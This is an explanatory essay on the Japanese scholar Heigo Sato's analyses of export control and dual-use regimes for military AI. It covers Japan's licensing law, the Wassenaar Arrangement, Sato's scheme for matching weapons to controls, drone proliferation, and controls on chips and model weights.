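# Heigo Sato on Export Control and Dual-Use Regimes for Military AI

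## Who Heigo Sato is and how export control works

Heigo Sato (佐藤丙午) is a professor of international relations at Takushoku University in Tokyo. He studies export control, in which states license exports of goods and technology, and arms control, in which states agree to limit weapons and their use. Export control is meant to keep weapons and dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, out of hostile or dangerous hands. Military artificial intelligence (AI) is hard to control this way because much of AI is software and know-how, which can cross a border without going through customs, and because a hospital and an army may use the same chip or program.

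Three pieces of Sato's work bear on how far either kind of control can govern military AI: a 2014 scheme for matching weapons to controls, a 2019 talk on whether export control can cover data and algorithms, and a study from 2017 to 2020 of how states make rules for new technology.

### Career and writings

Sato is from Okayama Prefecture and received his doctorate in political science from Hitotsubashi University in 1999, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's profile, *Heigo Sato*. He joined the National Institute for Defense Studies, the defence ministry's research institute, and moved to Takushoku University in 2006. KAKEN's *佐藤 丙午*, his entry in Japan's database of research grants, lists security trade control, technology transfer and conventional arms among his subjects. It also lists an article on AI that he published in CISTEC Journal in May 2019. The journal is published by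 the Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC), a foundation that advises Japanese firms and universities on export control.

Much of his work on the subject began as talks to an academic society on security and trade (日本安全保障貿易学会). He spoke at its first conference in September 2005, while still at the defence institute. The society's *第５期（2013年９月～）役員* (2014), a list of officers, lists him as president for the term that began in September 2013, and its *第８期（2019 年９月 15 ～）役員* (2020) lists him as vice-president for the term that began in 2019. Both boards had seats for two officials of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which runs Japan's export controls, and one for a director of CISTEC.

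The record of Sato's work consists of speaking outlines, a conference report, a grant report and articles, some of them hard to obtain. The outlines run to a page or two and often give only headings, so they need careful reading. Sato (2019), *人工知能の安全保障上の可能性と情報の管理について*, the outline of his AI talk, lists four entries under the question of why information deserves protection: privacy, intellectual property, patents, and "anything else?" The list shows what Sato thought worth raising, but not what he concluded.

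### From an agreed list to a licence

Export control usually starts with a control regime, a group of supplier states that agree on what to control and apply those controls through their own laws. METI's *安全保障貿易に係る機微技術管理ガイダンス* (2025), a guide for universities, describes four. The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from 1978, the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons, from 1985, and the Missile Technology Control Regime from 1987. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods and technology, dates from 1996.

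Once a regime has agreed on an item, each member writes it into national law. Japan does this under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. Cabinet orders name the items, and a ministerial ordinance sets the technical specifications. The exporter must classify the product by checking it against both. Under this system, called list control, the exporter needs a licence from the METI minister to ship a product that meets the specification, whatever the destination.

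The specifications can be very narrow. One entry in the electronics category covers "devices using superconducting materials", but the ordinance limits it to electronic components and circuits that can work below the material's critical temperature and also meet a further condition, such as having a resonant circuit with a Q value above 10,000 (a measure of how sharply the circuit picks out one frequency). The list's categories for advanced materials, computers, sensors and navigation equipment all cover dual-use items. METI's guide gives the example of carbon fibre, which is used in golf clubs and the wings of fighter aircraft.

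METI then looks at the buyer and the use. According to CISTEC's *超訳 外為法* (2025), a plain-language digest of the Act, officials ask whether the goods are likely to reach the stated user, whether that user will use them, whether the use could endanger international peace and security, and whether the user will look after them properly. METI can refuse the licence or attach conditions, such as reporting where the buyer installed a machine or seeking consent before re-exporting it. Exporting without a licence carries up to seven years in prison, or ten if the goods relate to weapons of mass destruction.

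A list based on specifications leaves out items that fall just below them, many of which a weapons programme can use. Catch-all control therefore covers nearly all unlisted goods and technology, with food and timber the main exceptions, and requires a licence when the end use or end user raises concern. An exporter may learn of the concern from a contract, the customer, or METI's published list of foreign users to watch. METI may also notify the exporter to apply for a licence. If only the buyer's identity raises concern, the exporter checks the sale against METI guidelines and needs no licence if the goods are clearly for something other than weapons.

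How much this demands depends on the destination. Rules in force since October 2025 work as follows.

| Destination | The exporter learns of a weapons use or a user of concern | METI sends a notice |
|---|---|---|
| 27 "Group A" states with strict controls of their own, including the United States and South Korea | No licence under catch-all control | Licence needed |
| Most other states | Licence needed where the concern is weapons of mass destruction; where it is conventional arms, only for specified goods | Licence needed |
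| Ten states under a UN arms embargo | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The "specified goods" in the middle row are new, and several of them matter for military AI. They include integrated circuits, drones and their parts, radar and navigation instruments, machine tools, and test equipment. Before the 2025 reform, an exporter who knew that an unlisted processor was going into a conventional weapon in one of these countries did not have to apply for a license unless METI had sent a notice.

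Sato took an early interest in whether export controls should focus on the item or its user. *アメリカの安全保障政策と輸出管理* (Sato 2005), the outline of his first talk to the society, contrasts two American approaches. The first, known by the slogan "fewer barriers but higher barriers", aims to pick out the items that matter and guard them closely. Sato noted that in practice this shortens the list without making control stricter. The second focuses on who is trying to import and for what purpose, and aims to spare exporters complicated and inefficient rules. Japan now uses both, and the second leaves much of the investigation to the exporter.

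### Technology passed to people

The Act also covers technology, meaning the specific information needed to design, make or use a controlled item. This includes blueprints, computer programs, training sessions and consultants' advice. The means of delivery makes little difference. CISTEC explains that an email, a telephone call or a conversation may require a licence.

For technology transfers, the recipient's identity can matter more than whether the technology leaves Japan. A resident of Japan who passes listed technology to a non-resident needs a licence even if both are in the same laboratory in Tokyo, and a foreign student counts as a non-resident for the first six months. Since people can also act for a foreign state after settling in Japan, the rules treat some transfers between residents as "deemed exports". These are transfers to residents who work under contract for a foreign government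 or company, who are so financially dependent on a foreign government that they are under its control, or who act in Japan on a foreign government's instructions. Some employees are exempt, for instance when their Japanese employer's orders take priority.

A technology transfer occurs when the other side gains the use of the information. An engineer who flies out to repair a customer's machine transfers technology by teaching the customer how to repair it, but not by doing the repair without explaining anything. The rules normally don't cover storing one's own files on a foreign server, but they do cover letting a foreign customer run a controlled program over the internet.

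Two exemptions greatly narrow export control. Nobody needs a licence to share technology that is already public, or to make technology public, including open-source code and anything posted online for anyone to download free. Basic scientific research that is not aimed at a particular product is also exempt. Both exemptions are easy to defend, since a licence can do little to control information that everyone has, and universities could hardly work without the exemptions. As a result, a developer who publishes software freely ordinarily faces no licensing decision.

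METI grants and refuses licences, inspects exporters and can ban offenders from exporting for up to three years. CISTEC has none of these powers. Sato describes CISTEC as an intermediary between METI and industry in *Japan's Arms Export and Defense Production Policy*, a paper from his time as a visiting scholar in Washington in 2015. It was set up after the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair of 1987, when it emerged that a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian firm had supplied the Soviet Union with restricted machine-tool equipment. It provides explanations and advice so that firms can classify their products and check their customers before they apply to METI.

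### The Wassenaar Arrangement in 2026

Of the four regimes, Wassenaar is the most relevant to military AI because its lists cover conventional weapons and related electronics. It succeeded COCOM, the Cold War body through which Western states restricted technology exports to the communist bloc. States agreed to create Wassenaar in December 1995, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. By then, COCOM's members had decided to help Russia enter the world market for high technology, and Russia is now a member of Wassenaar.

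Wassenaar's members agree on a munitions list and a dual-use list and exchange information about transfers, but each licenses exports under its own laws, so two members may reach opposite decisions on the same sale. Wassenaar is not a treaty, unlike the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which places legal obligations on the states that join it. Changes to the Wassenaar lists need consensus, so any one of the 42 members can block an addition.

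Russia has used its veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The regime still functions to some extent. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed survey equipment and parachutes, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater cameras and lights that no longer had military significance. These updates are useful, but the additions that failed are more important. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions, and that a growing number of states, together with the EU, adopted the same controls on their own.

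At first, individual EU countries drew up their own control lists, which could differ in wording, legal form and coverage. Hogan Lovells' law firm briefing *EU updates dual-use control list* includes France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden among them. An exporter might need a licence in one EU country but not in its neighbour. According to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, the member states agreed in June 2025 that uniform controls were feasible and necessary, and the European Commission added the national entries to the common EU list that September.

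The Commission went further a year later. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) lists chipmaking and inspection equipment and certain advanced computing chips among the additions. Some follow decisions by the regimes, while others rest on extra commitments that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar. *Check your material master*, a guide by the software firm AEB, dates the new list's publication in the EU's Official Journal to 19 November 2026. Japan has also added its own semiconductor and quantum items, and CISTEC now lists cooperation with allies and like-minded states, alongside the regimes, as a source of Japan's list.

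The other regimes have had similar trouble. The EEAS reports that the missile regime held no plenary in 2025 because its members could not agree on a chair. Even so, SIPRI found no significant effort to dismantle any of these bodies, which suggests that many governments still value them. Wassenaar's members planned to meet again in December 2026, with South Korea as chair. For advanced chips, though, like-minded states already rely on a narrower agreement. They can act faster than Wassenaar, but their agreement does not bind suppliers outside it.

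### Japan's arms exports and Sato's view of them

Japan controls weapons exports under the same Act as dual-use goods, but for decades politics mattered more than the licensing tests. In 1967 the government ruled out arms sales to communist countries, countries under UN embargo and countries involved in conflicts. In 1976 it called for "restraint" towards everyone else, which in practice came close to a ban. From 1983 governments made 21 exemptions, and in April 2014 the Abe government replaced the old rules with three principles: prohibit certain transfers, permit others after strict examination, and control what the recipient does with the equipment. Exports of finished equipment were still largely limited to rescue, transport, warning, surveillance and minesweeping until the government removed that limit in April 2026. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Revision of the Defense Equipment and Technology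 Transfer System* (2026) summarises the new rules. Japan may in principle transfer any defence equipment, including lethal weapons, to countries that have signed a transfer agreement with it, of which there were 17 at the time. Countries where fighting is under way remain excluded in principle, and a recipient may not pass the equipment on without Japan's consent.

Sato supports arms transfers and does not think they should be kept to a minimum. In *From the "Three Principles of Arms Exports"* (2014), he called the new principles "conservative and restrictive" compared with American and European policy, and wanted the government to find ways of stimulating a reluctant defence industry. In the 2015 paper, he described the total ban as a "myth" that had kept Japanese companies out of international markets and joint development. But he thought that Japan, though it knew how to verify the end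 use of dual-use goods, had "no credible expertise on defense trade", and he questioned whether METI had the capacity to judge which weapons to approve. He proposed a permanent council, preferably in the prime minister's office, to decide on arms trade and the direction of defence production, supported by post-shipment checks and end-use monitoring. When the government opened up lethal exports in 2026, he again spoke in favour of the trade, this time on grounds of military readiness. He told AFP, in The Jakarta Post's *Japan overhauls decades-old weapons export rules* (2026), that Japan should use peacetime to build a system for the smooth exchange of weapons and ammunition between allies. He said exports would give defence contractors steady maintenance work, and that a country that both buys and sells arms might have a better chance of receiving help in a long war.

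## The 2014 scheme: which weapons suit export control

Sato returned to American policy in a talk, dated September 2011 in CISTEC's records, on the Obama administration's export control reform. He noted that earlier administrations had swung between the "what" and "who" approaches from his 2005 talk. Exporters faced two control lists written on different principles and three licensing agencies, whose separate computer systems did not share even license refusals.

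The administration planned a single list with three tiers, which Sato described in an outline published by CISTEC. Tier 1 was for anything related to weapons of mass destruction, and for items that gave a critical military or intelligence advantage and that only the United States could supply. Exporters would need a licence to send these anywhere. Tier 2 was for items that gave a "substantial" advantage and that allies and other partners could also supply. Exporters could send these to approved destinations under a general authorisation or a licence exception. Tier 3 was for widely available items that gave a "significant" advantage, and these would need no licence.

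The tiers thus ranked items by availability as well as military importance. Refusing a licence does little good if the buyer can go to another supplier. One of the reform's principles was to update the list as technology matured and became easier to get.

Sato ended by noting that non-proliferation policy was moving from a strategy of denial to a "technology governance approach", a phrase he did not define. It probably meant letting allies have more of the technology while controlling what they did with it, because the plan also barred re-exports from approved destinations to unapproved ones. Sato expected re-export rules to become stricter even as Tier 3 items could be exported freely.

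### Diffusion and destructiveness

In March 2014, Sato applied a similar test to weapons in a talk to the security trade society. The talk was part of a session on unmanned technology and export control, and CISTEC's *第17回研究大会* (2014), the conference programme, gives its subtitle as "possibilities and limits of control".

Sato began by distinguishing unmanned weapons from automatic ones. Seigo Iwamoto, an international lawyer who spoke in the same session, explained part of this distinction in slides published by CISTEC. A weapon with a human "in the loop", such as a remotely piloted drone, can attack only when a person commands it to. With a human "on the loop", an operator oversees the weapon and can stop it. Sato asked how much human judgement should stay in the loop and whether armies should leave the decision to attack to a system mounted on the weapon. As an example of the spread of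 unmanned weapons, he cited the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot from 2006.

Much of the outline deals with why armies want such weapons and what could go wrong. The benefits, which Sato took from an American defence department plan, are that unmanned systems can stay on task longer, do many jobs and spare soldiers' lives. His worries included bugs, jamming, legal responsibility and whether to allow machines that reproduce themselves. He also listed mass production versus "special design" as a problem for manufacturing and export. He did not develop this point, but a control list can more easily describe a part designed for a weapon than one mass-produced for all kinds of customers.

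The scheme takes up only a few lines of the outline, which is also on CISTEC's site, and has two rules. The first is that the choice of instrument depends on diffusion, or how widely a weapon has already spread. Sato proposed international treaties or codes of conduct for widely spread systems and control regimes for systems concentrated in a few hands. The second is that the goal depends on how destructive the weapon is. For highly destructive weapons such as nuclear arms, the goal is to maintain the gap between states that have them and states that don't, which prevents "horizontal" proliferation to new owners. For less destructive weapons, the goal is transparency, to prevent "vertical" proliferation, in which existing owners build up and improve their arsenals.

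Sato stated the rules separately. Combined, they give four cases.

| | Highly destructive: keep the gap | Less destructive: seek transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated: control regime | Nuclear arms, which few states have | No example from Sato |
| Widely spread: treaty or code of conduct | No example from Sato | Unmanned weapons, as Sato saw them in 2014 |

Sato judged that unmanned weapons were widespread and, "at present", not very destructive, so he thought states should aim for international rules on developing and deploying them. Such rules concern what a state does with its own forces, so a state could follow them and still sell drones to anyone. Sato closed the outline by asking what role export control should have, but he did not answer the question.

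### Enrichment equipment and cheap drones

Uranium enrichment equipment, which is not Sato's own example, shows how the rules work. It raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, slightly for reactor fuel and much more for a bomb. Few suppliers can make it, so a buyer who is refused has few other sellers to try, and misuse could do enormous harm. Under the scheme, those suppliers should form a control regime and try to keep the equipment from new owners. They did roughly this in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose origins METI traces to India in 1974, the year of its first nuclear test.

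But nuclear control also relies on a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. It therefore gives a legal basis to the same gap between states that suppliers maintain through export licences. The Arms Trade Treaty also combines treaty and export control, since it obliges its members to control arms exports, including those of some unmanned weapons. Sato's choice between treaty and regime is better read as a question of which to rely on more.

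A cheap armed drone belongs at the other end of the scheme. Its motors, cameras, batteries and radio links are on sale for civilian use, and a single small drone carries little explosive. States would do better to agree on how they may use such drones, and to report what they build, than to try to keep them from each other. Licensing can still stop the sale of a long-range model, even if it can't stop someone from fitting a grenade to a hobby drone. METI warns exporters in a leaflet that a drone may come under the unmanned aircraft entry on Japan's control list.

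### Harder cases

Sato's scheme is hard to apply to a weapon that is both widespread and highly destructive. Under the scheme, wide diffusion favors a treaty or code, while high destructiveness favors preserving a capability gap between states, which in this case has already closed. Chemical weapons come close to this case because many countries have the industry to make them. States responded with a treaty that bans the weapons for everyone, and the Australia Group controls exports of the ingredients. The goal is for nobody to have the weapons, an option that Sato's scheme leaves out.

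An export control regime that suits a weapon when two countries make it will also suit it less when twenty do. By then, a treaty needs the consent of many more owners, some of which have just paid for the weapon. The American reformers planned to revise their list as items became easier to get, but Sato did not say when states should change instruments, or whether they should negotiate a treaty early, while the regime still works.

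Sato did acknowledge that automatic weapons had "not appeared", so any discussion of controlling them became an argument about their potential. Nobody can measure how widely a weapon has spread before anyone owns it, and they can only predict how destructive it would be. A paper from the National Institute for Defense Studies, Sato's former employer, found the same difficulty with lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), commonly described as weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Since no such weapon existed, governments had no common understanding of what they were discussing. But its parts were dual-use technology that industry already had, so the risk of someone converting them was unavoidable.

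Others saw a reason to act in the fact that the weapons did not yet exist. A campaigner, writing for Leeds Beckett University (2015) from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss LAWS, said openly that the aim was to ban weapons before they existed. The campaigner's group put proliferation first among ten dangers. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* makes a similar case for preventive arms control while only precursors and demonstration models exist. If states wait for reliable figures on diffusion, the weapon will have spread by the time they have them.

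In 2024 the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation, argued in its *Submission on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* that the question of whether current weapons fit an agreed definition should not obscure their growing autonomy. Focusing on autonomy helps with Sato's problem, since states can track how far particular functions, such as target recognition, have spread without first agreeing on what a lethal autonomous weapon system is.

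Sato's scheme does not consider a weapon's military usefulness. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), drawing on past successes and failures, argue that whether arms control works depends on its desirability and feasibility. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against how horrible people think it is, while feasibility covers the social and political conditions for a deal. Cheap drones, for example, are suited to a treaty under Sato's rules because they are widespread and individually weak, but an army that depends on them has a strong reason to refuse one.

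### Chertoff's case for a control regime

Four years after Sato's talk, Philip Chertoff, a Harvard law student, proposed in *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation* (2018) that the Wassenaar Arrangement put military-grade LAWS and their critical components under export control to keep them from terrorists and other hostile non-state groups. Sato had reserved export control for concentrated weapons.

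Chertoff thought such groups more likely than professional armies to misuse LAWS. Armies want weapons that behave predictably, whereas a group that sets out to kill indiscriminately needs predictability less. He doubted that any government would give up LAWS just because terrorists might acquire them, which left controls on transfers as the remaining option. He also did not expect LAWS to arrive at a single moment. He pointed to Israel's Harpy and Harop, which circle an area until they find a target, and to the South Korean sentry gun that Sato had cited.

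Chertoff then applied Wassenaar's four criteria for adding a dual-use item: whether it is available outside the member states, whether members can control its export effectively, whether they can specify it clearly and objectively, and whether another regime already covers it. He believed LAWS did well on all four. Little development took place outside Wassenaar's members and states with matching controls, few researchers had the expertise, and no other regime covered the weapons. Defining them would require care. In 2013 Wassenaar had worded an entry on "intrusion software" so broadly that it threatened ordinary work on fixing security flaws, and members did not agree on corrections until December 2017. But Chertoff thought an export list could use a wider definition than the CCW, one that included nearly autonomous weapons, because its purpose was to monitor sales.

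Chertoff argued that export controls would still be useful even though a group can buy a commercial drone and convert it. Blueprints and algorithms found online, he said, supply explicit knowledge but not tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from working with a technology. The conversions he knew of were crude, and in one a Mexican cartel had hung a bomb from a drone by a string. Iraqi militants had worked for nearly two decades to produce Islamic State's chemical projectiles. A group that wanted something better would have to get it from outside, where export licensing could stop the transfer. He accepted that some transfers would get past the controls, which he compared to overlapping sieves that make it harder to get through.

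Sato and Chertoff disagree more about the facts than about the rule for when export control suits a weapon. If only a few like-minded states could make LAWS, as Chertoff believed, Sato's scheme would favour a control regime. Sato was also classifying unmanned weapons in general, most of which people control remotely. He treated automatic weapons as a separate, unsettled case, so he and Chertoff could both be right about different weapons.

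They do conflict over whose behaviour needs controlling. Rules on development and deployment bind governments, but a terrorist group will ignore them. Export controls may hinder the group, but governments can still build what they like. Chertoff also gave great weight to the harm a weapon could do in the wrong hands. Sato's scheme rates a weapon regardless of who holds it, although a drone that is a minor weapon for a large army may be the most capable one a militia has.

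### What the spread of drones shows

Chertoff's argument about outside supply has held up fairly well for Yemen's Houthi movement. The SIPRI fact sheet *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) found that the Houthis received 9.1 per cent of Iran's exports of major arms in 2021–25. That figure covers more than drones, but it shows an armed group relying on a state for major arms. Chertoff's choice of Wassenaar looks weaker, because Iran isn't a member. The fact sheet also reports that Sudan's armed forces received equipment including armed drones during the civil war, in transfers involving at least five supplier countries, including Iran.

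Later evidence gives less support to his point about tacit knowledge. The Japan Institute of International Affairs, a Tokyo think tank, reported in 2024 that converted commercial drones had achieved a great deal in Ukraine at fairly low cost, and that governments in South-East Asia and Africa were keenly interested in them. This evidence shows that good results no longer require a military-grade drone, but not that a small group could achieve them, because it mostly concerns states with engineers and budgets.

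Sato's judgement that unmanned weapons were already widespread in 2014 was premature for attack drones. Hirohito Ogi, a researcher at the Institute of Geoeconomics in Tokyo, wrote in CISTEC Journal in March 2026 that production of these drones had long been concentrated in the United States and Israel. He writes that this changed with the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh and then the war in Ukraine, where small, mass-produced drones became more important as stocks of expensive precision missiles ran down. If Ogi is right, an export control regime might have had some effect on the spread of attack drones in 2014, when Sato was recommending rules of conduct.

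Sato's low rating of drones for destructiveness also needs another look. A small drone does little damage by itself, but Ogi argues that armies using them month after month can wear an enemy down and strike far behind the front. Sato did not say whether he was rating a single weapon or a whole campaign. If the rating is for a campaign, drones are moving towards the category where his scheme offers the least useful advice, weapons that are both widespread and highly destructive.

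The United States and Iran accounted for 86 per cent of military drone exports, as Udinmwen reported in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia* (2026). Δημητράτος (2026), in *SIPRI*, a Greek article on the same SIPRI data, gives the period as 2022 to 2025. Having two dominant suppliers is not enough for a control regime here, because they were arming opposite sides of the same war and are very unlikely to agree on what to control. Sato's rule needs a further condition, that the few who have the technology also want to keep it from the same people. Export figures also leave out the drones that Russia and Ukraine build for themselves. George and colleagues put Iran's share of all major arms exports in 2021–25 at 0.3 per cent, so its rise as a drone exporter suggests that the barrier to entry is low.

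Parts may be easier to control than finished drones. On 19 October 2026 China announced revised licensing rules for drones, critical components, software and technology above set technical thresholds, to take effect on 18 November, according to DIGITIMES's *China tightens drone export controls, extending restrictions to critical components, technologies* (2026). Militarnyi's *China to Tighten Export Controls on Drone Engines, Autopilots and Communication Systems* (2026) names some of the components in its title. Ogi suggests that China's production base may be displacing the old American and Israeli lead. If China refuses a licence, foreign assemblers that depend on Chinese parts will be affected, even if many countries can assemble drones. So a weapon can be widely diffused even when one of its components is not, and the same may be true of AI systems and the advanced chips they run on.

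Sato's scheme does not cover a single supplier acting alone with its own control list, as China is doing with drones. Such a supplier needs nobody's consent and can choose its targets. Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026) reported that on 5 August Beijing ordered strict case-by-case review of listed drones, key components and related technology bound for the United States, and withdrew simplified licensing for them. The commerce ministry cited national security and its non-proliferation obligations. Later that month, Hill's *US apply UAS tariffs amid fear of foreign dependency* (2026) reported American tariffs of up to 100 per cent on foreign drones and components.

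Sato had asked about this kind of rivalry in September 2015, in the outline of a talk on unmanned technology published by CISTEC. He noted that the CCW meeting that April had treated drones separately from LAWS, that some states opposed a ban, and that countries differed in their technical level. He listed "arms race or non-proliferation" among the problems for export control, again without an answer. Export control suits non-proliferation, where suppliers share an interest in keeping a weapon from others. In an arms race the suppliers are each other's targets, and licensing becomes one more way to hold back a competitor. The United States has had military drones for longer than almost anyone, so China's August order can't have been meant to stop it from acquiring them, and looks much more like a move in an arms race.

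## The 2019 question: can export control cover data and algorithms?

China can license exports of drone engines and autopilots because suppliers have to ship them. Much of military AI is harder to control because suppliers can send it as a file, and some of it never leaves the company that made it. Sato discussed this problem in two talks, to AI researchers in June 2018 and to the security trade society in March 2019.

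### AI as an enabler

Sato gave the 2018 talk at the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. Two months earlier, more than 3,000 Google employees had asked the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a US defence department programme. According to the society's report of the session, 人工知能学会 (2018), Sato described AI as an "enabler" that makes existing weapon systems more accurate and faster, in everything from logistics to running the battlefield, and said military AI would not mean killer robots like the Terminator.

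He illustrated this with the targeting cycle, NATO's process for deciding on an attack. An army finds a target, fixes its position, tracks it, selects it for attack, engages it and assesses the result. Fast computing helps at every stage, but each stage needs different technology. Finding a target depends on detecting and identifying objects, while assessment requires software that evaluates the result and recommends whether to strike again. Armies already had systems that did the calculations for finding and fixing targets under time pressure.

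This makes "military AI" hard to put on a control list. A list entry needs a specification that an exporter can check, and no single figure measures what AI adds to an attack, because the software differs from stage to stage. Regulators could write an entry for each stage, but an entry that covered methods for detecting a tank would also cover medical software, because the same methods can detect a tumour on a scan. Sato made a similar point about Project Maven, which sorted through images and sound recordings. He thought it was closer to intelligence work than to combat, and that little except the source of the data distinguished the processing from ordinary commercial activity.

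Sato had suggested a stage-by-stage approach himself in a September 2014 article, which the National Institute for Defense Studies paper summarises. One of his three options for LAWS was to break the weapon into its component technologies and fit each into existing export controls according to its military risk. The targeting cycle shows that this would involve many components, many of which have civilian uses.

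Sato also said that armies would limit what they accepted. War is a means to a political end, so commanders will not want a weapon that may depart from that end, and an algorithm that worked at first may not adapt to new surroundings as well as an army requires. But terrorists could still use civilian AI, and China had a policy of merging civilian and military technology, so much depended on how researchers and companies responded. Kentaro Minami of the Foreign Ministry, who spoke after Sato, gave the government's position that Japan had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons, but that hasty regulation should not hold back civilian technology.

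### What Sato asked in 2019

Nine months later, Sato asked what export control could do about such technology. In the outline of his 2019 talk, published by CISTEC, he listed "design" and "operation" as the things to control in LAWS. Export control governs neither directly, because it applies when a designer passes something to a foreign operator. Sato's remaining questions mostly concern cases where that transfer is hard to pinpoint.

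He began with the US Export Control Reform Act of August 2018, which required the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. CISTEC's *米国輸出管理改革法（ECRA）に関する基本的 QA* (2019), a guide issued ten days after Sato's talk, explains the two terms. The Commerce Department had named 14 candidate fields for emerging technologies, including AI and machine learning, microprocessors, advanced computing, data analytics and robotics. It had not yet named any foundational technologies, but CISTEC expected them to be existing products that exporters could sell freely and in which the United States wanted to keep its lead. Before controlling a technology, officials had to consider how far other countries had developed it, whether controls would harm its development in the United States, and whether they would limit its spread.

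Sato noted that the Act concerned the stage before list control. The American process starts with the name of a field rather than an agreed specification. A field name is too broad to use as a control, because "data analytics" covers the work of most banks and supermarkets. CISTEC expected the chosen technologies to go on the ordinary American control list, and the Act also requires the government to propose them to the regimes. The Act therefore lets officials start on a specification earlier, but they still have to write one.

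Sato next discussed controls on technology that nobody intends to export. American law covers some of it by treating disclosure to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. The rules also apply to American technology abroad. CISTEC warned that a Japanese company might need an American licence to show such technology to its own employee in Japan if the employee came from an embargoed country.

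Technology that a company shows to no one stays outside these rules. A government could order companies to guard it, but CISTEC argued against this in a June 2025 paper on reforming the system. It said companies would have to classify products still in research that they might never sell abroad, and could be penalized when their technology is stolen. CISTEC would rather punish the thief under trade secret law. It also noted that when Japanese law requires companies to protect information, they usually get something in return, such as a subsidy or access to government secrets. The objection is reasonable for most products but weaker for an AI model that a thief can copy in full, because the copy may be abroad before anyone can prosecute.

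### Data, people and unreliable AI

Sato then asked who owns the information that private companies collect, and how it might serve national security. His examples were Alibaba, Rakuten, Yahoo and the American technology giants. Export control is poorly suited to such data because there is often no exporter. Someone who shops on a foreign website sends data abroad with every order, and licensing officers could not examine each one.

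Governments can restrict data through other laws. CISTEC's *2025年度 安全保障輸出管理調査報告書 制度・手続編* (2026) describes how China's data security law and its revised laws on espionage and state secrets have made it hard for companies to obtain even ordinary business data. Such laws can keep data in a country, but they also obstruct normal trade. Sato seems to have had a further drawback in mind, since he listed China's model of public security, the "reassurance and problems" of a "super" surveillance society, and control of social media under the problems of state control of information.

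Export control can cover a narrower kind of data, namely technical information about listed goods. CISTEC cites METI's answer that an engineer who types controlled technical information into a generative AI chatbot is in substance transferring technology if the provider's terms allow it to use what customers enter. The provider may never have asked for the information. This rule covers the design of a controlled machine tool, for example, but not the millions of ordinary photographs that might train a system to recognise targets.

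Sato paired algorithms with data labelling, which means marking what each image or recording contains so that a model can learn from it, and called this a problem of human capital. People take such skills with them when they change jobs. Japan's rules have a large gap here, because a Japanese citizen who goes abroad to work for a foreign company becomes a non-resident, and the law does not cover technology that one non-resident passes to another abroad. CISTEC wants the government to close this gap. The United States goes further for advanced chips. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to support their development or production in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, even if no American technology changes hands.

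In the last part of the outline, on the spread of AI, Sato asked how someone might use AI that lacked "reliability", and added the words "necessity and sufficiency". He probably meant that poor AI may be good enough for some users. That fits his 2018 remarks about armies, and Chertoff's argument that a group trying to kill indiscriminately has less need for a predictable weapon. It is also a problem for list control, which usually covers only items above a minimum performance. A threshold that stops the best systems lets through mediocre ones that such a group could use. Sato ended by asking what methods there were besides list control.

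### Chips, closed weights and open weights

Sato's outline leaves that question open. Later rules suggest the answer differs for the chips that run AI, the weights of closed models and the weights of open ones. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while developers of open models publish them for download.

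Chips are the easiest of the three to control, since they are physical goods with measurable performance. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips for AI and supercomputers, and of the equipment to make them. Japan added high-performance chipmaking equipment to its own controls in May 2023, and METI's advisory committee on export control presented this as a supplement to Wassenaar. Even for chips, though, the specifications proved inadequate: according to CISTEC, American officials found that chips and equipment below the original thresholds could still produce generative AI and advanced chips, so they extended the controls to less advanced products. CISTEC connects this extension with the "foundational" technologies of the 2018 Act.

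The American rules have also changed with the government. At the end of its term, the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many AI chips some of them could buy. The Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule, but by 10 June 2025 it had neither published the withdrawal nor explained what would replace it. It has been more consistent about smuggling, and in March 2026 CISTEC reported strong American concern that chip-related goods were reaching China through Malaysia and Taiwan.

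A customer can also rent computing time on chips in an American data centre instead of importing them, and American export rules did not cover such rentals as of June 2025. The House of Representatives passed a bill in September 2024 to add remote access to the 2018 Act, and its committee on China again called for controls in an April 2025 report on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Japan's 2013 rule on running controlled programs over the internet does not settle the matter, because a customer who rents chips usually brings its own program. CISTEC expects that if Japan decides to regulate AI computing in the cloud, it will extend the 2013 rule and have to define which kinds of processing need a licence.

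Closed weights are a harder case, though some control may be possible. The Biden rule would also have required licences for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but not for open weights. This gave officials a threshold to check, but the amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to a model's military usefulness. In Japan, a general-purpose model does not obviously count as listed technology, because it is not tied to any listed item. Catch-all control looks more promising, but it regulates whoever sends the technology, so it does little to prevent theft.

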